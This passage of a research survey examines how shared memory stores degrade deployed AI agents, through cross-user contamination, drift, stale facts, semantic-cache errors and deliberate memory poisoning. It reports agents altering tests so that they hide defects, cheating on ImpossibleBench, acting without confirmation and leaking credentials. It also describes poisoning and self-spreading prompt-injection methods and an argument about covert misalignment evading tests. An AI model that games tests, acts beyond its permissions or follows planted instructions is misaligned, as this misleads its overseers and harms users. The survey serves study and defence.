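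If one request in 200 met a misleading convention and 60% of those went wrong, contamination would spoil 0.3% of requests, or 30 a day for a company that makes 10,000 requests a day. A team whose members keep asking similar questions could have a much higher $e$. On Slack, the convention is always in a copy's context because the whole history is included, but most real tasks would be unrelated to it.

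The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. The design allows at most 306 runs with a convention present, and three runs of one pairing will tend to agree because they use the model's least random setting. The number of conventions is a better guide to how informative the experiment can be.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on a model newer than GPT-4o, but newer models have made similar errors in related tests. Hu and colleagues gave four recent models other users' preferences along with the current user's. They labelled each preference with its owner and told the agents not to let other users' preferences replace the current user's, but some agents used them anyway. An audit attributed 3.5% of failures on personal errands, and 3.4% on coding tasks, to another user's preference. On coding, the share ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek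 v4-flash to 10.7% for Google's Gemma 4. These figures are not comparable with the 57–71%, because they are shares of all failures and the audit counted a case only if a judging model confirmed it all three times.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 with notes the models had written. All the notes came from sessions with the same simulated user, so the rules in them spread between kinds of task but not between people. This is still contamination, and a team's shared store could easily hold the same rules.

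In one experiment, an agent did a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note, which was given to a new session facing a simulated task with much higher stakes, where investigating revealed a reason to check with the user first. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right fix. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken, such as a permission check that gave unknown roles administrator rights. The researchers counted how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

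| Model | Acts without asking (coding tasks): no memory | With a note | Hides a defect: no memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 81.3% | 11.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 49.4% | 12.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 38.3% | 3.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.6 hid defects in 36% of cases without notes and 96% with them. Fable 5, the strongest Claude model tested, was much less affected, but newer models were not generally less affected. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the test-repair notes raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 45 for Opus 4.8. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the memory was always in the context and did not apply to the tasks, so these figures also measure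 susceptibility.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a rule can come to be applied where it doesn't hold. Let $sc(H)$ be the situations in which the lesson of a session $H$ holds, and $sc(m)$ the situations that the wording of a note $m$ covers. First, a copy can write the note too broadly, so that $sc(m)$ extends beyond $sc(H)$. For example, "No need to check with me", said during a clean-up, becomes "do not ask for confirmation". Suppose acting at once is right only in context $c_0$. A copy that follows its notes to the letter does no harm if the note mentions $c_0$, but if the note omits it, the copy acts wrongly with probability $P(x \neq c_0)$, where $x$ is the context in which it acts. Second, the note can be accurate, but the copy that reads it applies it outside $sc(m)$.

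A judging model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But raw transcripts, which preserve the instruction's original wording, also raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting without asking on the coding tasks from 0.6% to 33%. Notes at the narrow end of the judge's scale led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest, so a person checking a store for overbroad notes would miss many that lead to unsafe actions.

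### Cleaning entries before storage

Yang and colleagues tried to stop contamination by using GPT-4o to rewrite each record before the system stores it. Their sanitiser keeps the task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and removes instructions that suited only the original user. If it can't separate the two safely, the system doesn't store the record.

The sanitiser cut the contamination rate from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU, and only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. Slack's shared state is conversation, so removing the sentences that state a convention removes the convention. Clinical records also contain code, and the sanitiser cleaned the text around the code but left the rule in the code itself.

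For example, one user asks how a patient's respiration changed between the first and last readings of an intensive-care visit, and wants only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracts the lowest reading from the highest. The sanitiser deletes the request for the size alone, which was the only clue that the code served a special request, and the system stores the code unchanged under what now looks like the ordinary question. A later user who asks the ordinary question gets 26, when the right answer is −1. Highest minus lowest isn't generally the size of the change between the first and last readings, so the code may have been wrong for the first user too, which would make this partly a plain coding mistake.

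How well a rule survives cleaning depends on its place in the code. Rounding is a single function call, and a copy that writes most of its own code will probably not reproduce it. Cleaning cut transformation contamination from 67% to 7% on eICU, but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III. More than half of the MIMIC-III queries join several tables, and Yang and colleagues think the agent copied the stored code more often because writing its own was harder. Procedural contamination fell only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. Procedural rules can shape a whole program, including the order in which it joins tables, so deleting a single line doesn't remove them.

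Yang and colleagues suggest storing a clean description of the task and having the agent write new code each time. This should remove rules hidden in code but would lose much of the benefit of keeping worked examples.

### Wrong answers that look right

On eICU, nearly all of the failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, because the inherited logic tended to break code for the more complicated database. A missing answer wastes the user's time, but the user knows to ask again. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong list of five lab tests has no reason to check it and may use it in a report.

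A wrong answer can also feed back into the store. Some of the systems described earlier learn from whether an attempt seemed to succeed, and code that runs and returns a list looks like a success. The store may then keep the second user's answer as another example, without the sentence about the dashboard that explained it. Yang and colleagues reset the memory between trials, so their rates don't include this effect. If better agents produce code that runs more often, some contamination that would have caused a crash will instead produce a wrong answer.

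Ordinary test scores can also miss the problem. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory at Amazon for agents running on recent Claude and GPT models. Each simulated user had preferences for the file name, date format, sections and markup of a summary document that went with every task. When the researchers gave agents the wrong user's memory, the agents passed as many tasks as before, but the documents met only 21–33% of the preferences, compared with 78–90% with the right user's memory.

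### When a cache answers a different question

An answer cache can give one user's answer to another without any model processing the new question. The software finds the stored question most similar to the new one and returns its answer if the similarity meets a set threshold. "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" score as highly similar but need different answers.

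The comparison is between two questions, when what matters is whether the stored answer fits the new question. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) shows why adjusting the threshold can't fix this. Let $q^+$ be a new question that the stored answer fits and $q^-$ one that it doesn't. If

$$\cos(E(k), E(q^-)) \ge \cos(E(k), E(q^+))$$

where $E$ gives the embedding and the cosine measures similarity, then every threshold that lets $q^+$ through also lets $q^-$ through. Such pairs are common, because an added condition can change the answer while hardly moving the embedding.

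Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured the effect on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries. The last column below shows their error rate divided by the share of requests that the cache answered.

| Requests | Threshold | Answered from cache | Wrong, as share of all requests | Wrong, as share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
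| Chat | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Chat | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Search | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| Search | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| Search | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 12.6% |

A stricter threshold reduces the total number of wrong answers, partly because the cache answers fewer questions. For chat prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved cache use without making cached answers more reliable. The true error rates are probably lower than the measured ones, because a human check found that the benchmarks' labels of right and wrong matches were unreliable at high similarity.

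Other measurements vary widely. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports that more than 97% of cached answers were right at a threshold of 0.8. In *MeanCache* (2024), the open-source tool GPTCache gave false matches for 233 of 700 questions that had no match in the cache, and the paper's own system gave 89. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache on shopping instructions with the same structure but different items, and all of its matches were wrong. The error rate evidently depends on how often people ask different things in nearly the same words, so an operator can't rely on someone else's benchmark to estimate it.

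A second model can check whether the stored answer fits the new question before the software returns it. Xin and Abouelseoud found that a small ready-made checker did worse on search queries than the similarity threshold alone. After they trained it on examples from each dataset, it did better than the threshold at all 18 settings they tested. Without such a check, the deployed model never receives the second question, so no test of the model could reveal the error, even with a full memory attached.

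### Whether sharing also corrects errors

A store can spread a correction as easily as a misleading rule. Yang and colleagues' experiment could not have detected corrections, because they kept only tasks the agent already got right. Wang and colleagues counted both new successes and new failures, and their shared memory raised pass rates by 11 to 14 points even on tasks that only other users with other agents had tried.

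The quality of what people share matters. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, some of which failed, the score fell by 5.9 points with shared notes and by 1.5 with private notes. The two drops aren't fully comparable, because the shared notes usually concerned the same website as the task and the private notes never did.

The most encouraging evidence that copies can repair a store comes from GitHub. Its coding assistant, Copilot, keeps facts about a code repository for its agents to share, with citations to the code that supports them. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) describes planting false facts that cited irrelevant or non-existent code. In every test case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradiction and updated the entry.

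The agents could do this because they could check the false fact against the code. That check would not catch a user's preference for rounded costs, because nothing in the code contradicts it. GitHub limits where preferences apply. According to its documentation, Copilot's code review uses facts about the repository and ignores individual users' preferences.

A store may not recover from false records without an outside check. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a single agent answer questions from a store and write its answers back, with no deletions. Usually, either the true records or the false ones took over. With frontier models, the false records took over in 85% of runs, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Admitting only answers that agreed with the rest of the store made the problem worse, because it protected whichever records were in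 the majority. Most of the facts were invented, which is a hard case for the models. When the facts were real and the store was unanimously wrong, the models copied the error 71% of the time on subjects where their own knowledge was weakest and 41% where it was strongest.

A deployed fleet gets more outside feedback than that agent did, because its users complain and its programs fail. When an entry is simply mistaken, each additional reader makes it more likely that someone will notice. Contamination is harder to correct through feedback because the entry is right for some of its readers. Suppose the billing office uses "last year" to mean the past twelve months and the research office uses it to mean the calendar year. If either office complains, the definition may be changed to suit that office, and the other will then get the wrong figure. The store has to keep both definitions and record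 which office each one is for.

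## How behaviour changes as memory accumulates

*Drift* is a gradual change in behaviour as memory accumulates, with the weights unchanged. Contamination can add to drift, but a single bad note can cause harm the day after a copy writes it, while drift appears only over a longer history. Drift has several sources: facts go out of date, summaries leave out conditions that the original notes included, retrieval gets worse as the memory store fills, and a long record of routine work can change what a copy treats as normal.

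### Facts that go out of date

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a friend back for dinner and gives the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and stores the account for next time. If the number later passes to someone else and a new request uses it, an agent that relies on its note will skip the lookup and pay the wrong person, even though the note accurately records what the agent saw and closely matches the new request.

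Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested agents on 700 tasks, many of this kind, in the simulated apps of AppWorld. An agent attempted each task six times. In one version the apps' data stayed the same, and in the other it changed without notice after the third attempt. With an ordinary retrieval memory, the agent succeeded in 83.4% of the last three attempts when the data stayed the same and 18.4% when it changed. An agent without memory succeeded in 68.9% after the change. On tasks that called for an action such as a payment, the agent with memory acted on the wrong target 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the agent without. The researchers chose each change so that it altered the right answer, so these figures measure the damage once a fact has changed, not how often facts change.

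*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test in which the tool that works for a task changes partway through, with no visible sign. Append-only memory, which keeps every entry available permanently, did well while the old tool still worked. After a full reversal, it succeeded only 21% of the time, compared with 31% for no memory and 95% for a memory that withdraws contradicted entries. A fixed program stood in for the language model, so the result shows how such a memory can fail but not how often a real model would follow it. Ren and Zhang's agents ran on language models, though fairly small ones.

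Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for memory to be worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the probability that retrieval returns an outdated value, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from entries that are still correct. Memory does net harm when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

Withdrawing an outdated entry promptly is harder if it has a long record of success. Their system estimates an entry's reliability from $s$ confirmations and $f$ contradictions as

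$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and withdraws it if $q$ falls below 0.3. An entry with 10 confirmations would need 25 contradictions, and one that a busy fleet had confirmed 1,000 times would need 2,335. The system avoids this delay by also withdrawing any entry whose recent success rate falls below 0.34.

Changes like these happen in ordinary work. In *SKILL.nb* (2026), memories built on version 15 of the software platform GitLab made agents do worse on later versions. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent for computational chemistry, reports that later runs kept reproducing an outdated setting until somebody corrected the stored entry. Recording where an entry came from is not enough to prevent this. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that the link from a note to its source stays correct after a newer record replaces that source, and the note itself looks the same.

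Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each answer with the few database records it depended on, and to reread those records before reusing the answer. This raised the success rate after a change from 18.4% to 70.6%, and reduced wrong-target actions from 143 to one. Automatic expiry was less effective. When changes came at irregular times, versions whose memories expired after two to four attempts succeeded in 66–70% of attempts after the change, compared with 89% for a version that checked its records.

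### Summaries that lose their conditions

Copies often write notes that are broader than the instructions behind them, as the experiments with Claude models showed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the stored memories of two agents, OpenJarvis and Hermes. OpenJarvis kept the restriction on only 4–11% of the stored proposals that had applied to a limited setting. Hermes still held the old value in 27–47% of cases after a revision. Across both agents, 86–100% of the stored proposals that users had never accepted appeared as confirmed facts.

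Repeatedly rewriting a memory can do similar damage, even when everything that goes into it is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles that it could solve without memory. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all of them at once, even after 50 rounds of rewriting, but when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The model had grouped puzzles with different structures and dropped the conditions that limited a lesson to one kind of puzzle.

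The researchers also let agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best point is the highest of several measurements, so chance probably exaggerates the drop from it. Comparing step 400 with no memory avoids that problem. At that step, two models were 10 points below their no-memory results, one was level, and Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above.

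### Stores that fill up

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* measures several kinds of drift separately. Its benchmark generates the history of one user's assistant in six settings, such as research or software planning. Each main history has 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, and the assistant answers test questions at ten points along the way. The researchers compared ten memory systems. These are the results for four of them when OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ran the assistant:

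| Memory | Facts no longer stored | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Repeated consolidation | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

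The raw history keeps every word, and the facts behind the 37-point drop never changed, so retrieval must have caused the drop. A search returns a limited number of passages, and as the history grows, similar passages about other people displace the right one. The much older GPT-4o mini also lost 37 points, since even a better model can't use a passage that the search doesn't return. In the runs with GPT-4o mini, the instructions discouraged the assistant from declining to answer, and it rarely admitted that it didn't know and increasingly gave somebody else's value.

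A newer model can also damage a memory that its predecessor maintained well. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in the consolidating system, the store lost an additional 64% of the facts it had held early on. The upgrade barely affected systems that search stored passages.

### What a copy treats as normal

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless routine use makes an agent less safe. In one experiment, an agent faced 20 software tasks, each with a note from its own earlier work that could lead it to expose a password or similar credential. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary conversations about services and configurations to its memory. No agent exposed a credential without these conversations, but with all 20,000 tokens, agents did so in 10–35% of tasks across seven combinations of model and platform. No agent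 pointed out the danger.

The note was the same each time, so the surrounding memory must have changed how the agents treated it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions carry less weight in a longer context, and that constant routine talk close to credentials makes handling them seem ordinary. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same conversations that lengthened the memory also added the routine talk. An equally long memory about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would be a useful comparison. The samples are also small, so a rate of 10% means two tasks out of 20.

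A second experiment tested office assistants with eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. A typical violation was giving one patient details from another's records. In the two simulated offices, designs that search widely reached violation rates of roughly 30–50% as memory grew, while one that keeps only recent exchanges mostly stayed at 10–20%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers selected requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. Rates also rose on randomly chosen requests, but from a lower level.

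The researchers then shuffled the history to see whether the order of events mattered. Violations still increased with the amount of memory, whether they shuffled blocks of 50 interactions or every interaction, though the effect shrank substantially for a design that arranges entries in a tree. They conclude that accumulated content is the main cause and order a secondary one. Testers may therefore learn something from a store with realistic content even if they can't reproduce the order in which it grew. This probably doesn't apply to memories that a model keeps rewriting, where the update schedule alone took GPT-5.4 from 100% to 52.6%.

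### One point on a curve

Let $A(\ell)$ be a copy's score on a fixed set of tasks after $\ell$ earlier sessions. A per-instance test on release day measures $A(0)$, and the premise of unchanging behaviour assumes that the score stays constant as $\ell$ grows. On a simulated shopping site, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured 20% success with no memory, 64% with a memory distilled from 8 examples, and 20% with one distilled from 128. A single test with a small memory would therefore also have been misleading. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that the ranking of memory designs reverses as histories get longer, so the best design can also depend on the length of use.

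To test a copy over time, the tester stops at several checkpoints, freezes the memory, and gives the copy the same probe tasks each time. The tester discards anything the copy writes during the probes so that they don't add to the memory. A copy without memory does the same tasks for comparison.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an agent through 1,867 Enron emails from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. In their controlled tests, the researchers therefore attribute a violation to memory only if the memory-free copy handles the same probe safely and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory store.

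Ren and Zhang also compare a changing world with a stable one. Writing $C$ for success when the data change and $U$ for success when they don't, their estimate of the damage is

$$(C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

The second bracket removes any improvement from practice. For retrieval memory the result was −64.8 points.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* goes further and locates the failing component. Let $A_1$ be the normal score, $A_2$ the score when the tester hands the copy the relevant stored entries, and $A_3$ the score when the tester hands it the original conversations. Then

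$$1 - A_1 = (A_2 - A_1) + (A_3 - A_2) + (1 - A_3)$$

where the terms on the right are the errors from retrieval, from writing, and from the model's use of what it reads. The choice of probes matters as well. Scores fell when the assistant had to use a fact in a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", instead of answering a direct question about it. Most of the wrong emails still looked complete.

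### From one agent's memory to a shared store

None of these studies tests a fleet. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* gives one assistant one user, Al-Tawaha and colleagues use a single agent that may serve many people, and Zhou and colleagues use a single memory with no language model choosing the tools. Ren and Zhang come closest to testing a shared store, in an experiment where 56 different tasks drew on one pool of notes and the wording of each request kept changing. With retrieval memory, the success rate was 91.7% when the data stayed the same and 25.6% when they changed. An agent without memory had a success rate of 72.6% after the change.

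The basic mechanisms should carry over, since a note has the same effect whoever wrote it, but a shared store would age much faster. If a thousand copies each complete five sessions a day, their store takes in 50 sessions about every 15 minutes. Crowding is likely to be worse, since other people's similar facts displaced the right answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that memory deteriorates faster when each update mixes different kinds of tasks, as a fleet's updates usually would.

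An outdated fact should be discovered sooner when more copies read it, but many of them may act on it before anyone records the first failure.

### Repeated correction

An operator who notices drift can delete entries or retrain the model until the tests pass again. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider what happens if the operator does this many times with the same imperfect tests. In their scenario, an AI system starts out aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers intend, but its long-term memory gradually changes its values. The developers correct the copies that the tests catch, and some of those drift again. Nobody corrects the copies that the tests miss, so hidden misalignment accumulates. (Goals that promote their own spread would speed this up, but the argument doesn't need them.)

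A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that 1% of aligned copies drift in each round, and that the tests have a permanent blind spot covering 5% of them. The share still aligned after $n$ rounds is

$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.05)^n$$

which is 61% after 1,000 rounds, leaving 39% misaligned and undetected. If the tests instead missed any misaligned copy 5% of the time at random, the next round would usually catch it, and the undetected share would settle at about 0.05%. Tests that never change are more likely to have permanent blind spots.

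Clymer and colleagues say the argument needs three conditions. There must be far more covertly misaligned versions of a model than aligned ones. Small changes must be able to lead from one kind to the other without hurting performance. After many changes, a model must tend to end up among the more numerous versions, wherever it started. They state the conditions for changes to a model's weights, but say a similar argument applies to other kinds of selection. As far as they know, nobody has tested these conditions.

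They raise the best reply themselves. Covert misalignment is as specific a state as alignment, because the system has to pursue the wrong goals, hide this from every test and still do its job well. There is no obvious reason why random changes would favour it. Evading a test may also damage abilities the system needs for its work, in which case selecting for good performance would also select against covert misalignment.

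Clymer and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents and found that alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because selection removed the fastest drifters first. How fast it fell depended heavily on the number of slow drifters at the start. When they trained two real models further on neutral data, one hardly changed, and the other became more misaligned and then less so. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either wrong or harmless in practice.

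A milder version of the problem can occur without hidden goals. If an operator cleans a store using the same 40 probes every month, any harmful entry that those probes miss will remain. Changing the probes between rounds makes such an entry less likely to survive every round. If the weights are fixed, the operator can also empty the store, which returns the copies to the state that the release tests covered but discards everything they have learned.

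## Deliberate poisoning of shared memory

*Memory poisoning* means deliberately placing information in shared state so that later copies misbehave. It resembles an older attack, prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a third party misleading a model by slipping malicious instructions into its conversation. For example, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that opens the page obeys it. The instruction affects only sessions in which a copy opens the page, unless a copy saves it to a shared store, where it can affect other sessions too.

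*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email falsely claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every invoice from then on. If the memory store is shared, the next leak may come from the session of a colleague who never received the email, and the attacker doesn't need to know that the colleague exists.

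Poisoning is deliberate, unlike contamination, so the attacker can choose the subject and wording that will do the most damage. Some companies already do this for profit. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 Microsoft report that found 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning the memories of AI assistants during a 60-day period.

### Four conditions for harm

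A poisoned entry does harm only if four things happen. A copy or a person must write it to the store, the store must keep it until a relevant request arrives, the read path must retrieve it, and the copy that reads it must act on it. If $w$, $k$, $r$ and $a$ are the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = w\,k\,r\,a$$

Halving any one of the four halves the harm, and a defence that reliably blocks one step prevents the harm whatever happens at the other three. A different part of the system controls each step, so an operator can defend them separately.

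*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent can come to write a memory entry. It may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a skill. Only the first needs text that looks like a command, so an attacker can still use the other three when an operator screens for commands.

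Storage can weaken or strengthen a bad entry. A summary may leave it out, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that distilling an entry into a general lesson may give it higher priority in retrieval and make it seem more authoritative. A store that keeps its most-used entries may also keep bad ones. Whether an agent later retrieves the entry depends on how closely it matches the request, and whether the agent acts on it depends on the model and its permissions. For example, an agent can't forward an invoice if it can't send email.

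Suppose a fleet runs 50,000 sessions a day, the read path retrieves a poisoned entry in 2% of them, and copies act on it in 30% of those. The daily number of affected sessions is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.30 = 300$$

These figures are illustrative. The attacker had to succeed only once, but the entry continues to cause harm until somebody removes it, and after 30 days it has affected 9,000 sessions. A tester who ran 500 typical sessions with this store attached would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

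### What the experiments found

Attacks on agent memory have come to require less access. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to an agent's knowledge base, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. MINJA (2025) needed only an ordinary user's access. The attacker sent questions, and the agent itself wrote the bad records. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports that this happened in about 98% of attempts. Later attacks needed only a web page that the agent read during a task. Defences have improved too. Ahad and colleagues made five entries in the style of AgentPoison and five in the style of MINJA, and each of the four safety filters they tested caught all ten.

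MemoryDojo, published in November 2026, measures the steps separately. It contains 155 sequences of tasks, such as handling email or making bank payments, and supports five memory systems. The attacker gets one chance, by adding a passage to the result of a single tool call. The agent then carries on with ordinary tasks, starting each with a fresh context and whatever its memory system retrieves. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work:

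| Memory system | Bad entry stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Four of the systems stored the passage almost every time, and the model acted on it at nearly the same rate in each, so most of the difference between them came from retrieval. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only short facts about how things are related, and these often left the bad passage out. When another model tailored the passage to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to between 9% and 46%.

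The researchers also filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack and mixed the kinds of work. The attack then affected between 0% (Letta) and 5.3% (Memora) of later tasks, although 45% of Memora's sequences contained at least one affected task. Crowding apparently displaces bad entries from a full store, just as it displaces correct answers. A tester who plants one bad entry in an empty store may therefore overestimate the harm it would do in a busy one.

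MemoryDojo tests one agent's successive sessions, so it provides no direct evidence about copies running in parallel. It does show that resisting an instruction in the current session is not enough. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, yet every memory system in MemoryDojo let a planted passage influence an OpenAI model's later tasks in at least some conditions.

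Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 attack cases. On average across types of attack, Hermes stored the bad instruction 67% of the time and OpenClaw 34%. Once stored, the instruction influenced a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference came from the software around it.

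Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its saved memory into every new session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the settings that make memory useful also increase exposure to poisoning. They measured only the exposure, and two agents are too few to isolate the effect of any one setting. The conclusion is still plausible, because a copy must retrieve an entry before the entry can help or harm it. They excluded stores shared between users, where one successful write would reach more people.

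### Text that copies itself

A copy that acts on a poisoned entry may record what it did, which adds a second poisoned entry to the store. In the MemoryDojo runs in the table, between 18% and 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the poison got at least some of it from entries written or altered since the attack. Several entries that agree may also look like established practice.

Copying can carry poisoned content into memory stores that the attacker could never reach. The Agent Smith study (2024) simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs and showed a harmful image, which the agents could read, passing from one to the next. Real agents don't meet at random, and the studies from 2026 use more realistic patterns of contact.

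In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants were linked only by the documents that people shared for work or at home. An assistant that read a bad document could save the document's message and then repeat it in a report that someone else's assistant would read. In groups of 3 to 12, one bad document passed its goal to 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30 that started with three bad documents, the message reached 60–80% of the Luna assistants and 90–100% of the DeepSeek ones.

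Lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance to the message did. When an unaffected assistant opened a document carrying the message, it adopted the goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the documents that unaffected assistants opened carried the message. In the larger groups, 53% of affected assistants passed it to nobody, while in one run, 22 of the 30 affected assistants got it from a single document. Resetting an assistant's memory doesn't help for long if the document is still in circulation.

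In the main tests, assistants could contact an outside service that the attacker kept running, and these results depend on that access. An operator could block it with a list of approved sites. Without the service, the message degraded as assistants summarised and reworded it.

An attack can spread without people passing documents along. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested three open-source agent frameworks whose agents reread some of their own files on a schedule. A single message set off chains of three agents, including chains across frameworks, without any human action after the first message. The tests used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were old models by the end of 2026.

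*Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents pass on by open persuasion. Agents also saved the ideas to files, where they outlasted a reset of the context. The ideas failed to spread to agents that had an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. A warning takes up little context and should cost almost nothing in usefulness, though it may do less against a false fact that looks routine. (The next section covers how far a harmful course can spread when each affected copy affects others.)

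### A fault in memory that looks like a fault in the model

A poisoned shared store can cause many copies to start making the same mistake in the same week, which could easily be blamed on the model they share. Ahad and colleagues studied this confusion with three agents that used one store to write financial or medical reports. Planted documents led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited.

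The researchers took 64 failures that they knew came from memory and applied three automated methods that infer a failure's cause from session logs. The first attributed all 64 to the model, the second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. Only the first result matches the paper's summary, which says that the attribution system blamed the model every time.

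Trusting that method could lead a company to pay for retraining that doesn't fix the problem. In the paper's opening example, a company finds customer numbers in its board reports and retrains the model. The problem stops, then returns in the next reporting cycle because the bad document is still in the store. The example is hypothetical, and Ahad and colleagues argue the point without testing it. Retraining might make a model less likely to follow such a document, but the next model could still read it.

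Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model can't separate the two causes, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced the same logs. This limits investigators who never examine the store, but those who do can run the matched comparison described earlier, with the store attached and then empty, to learn whether the store is at least part of the cause. The agents' reasoning would also help, since it cited the planted document in 59 of 65 cases. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a failure back through retrieval to the original memory update before blaming the model or choosing a repair.

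Ahad and colleagues searched for the entry responsible by removing entries one at a time, starting with those retrieved most often, and rerunning the task until the failure stopped. This identified the right entry in 21 of 24 cases and flagged no entry in 14 harmless scenarios. A log of what each session retrieved would shorten the search, because an entry that never reached the context can't have caused the failure directly. The method works less well when either of two entries is enough to cause the failure, since removing one leaves the other in place. Text that copies itself creates this situation. *MemAudit* (2026), which also searches for poisoned entries after the harm has occurred, reports that repair is less effective when poisoning is denser.

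### Removing an entry and what grew from it

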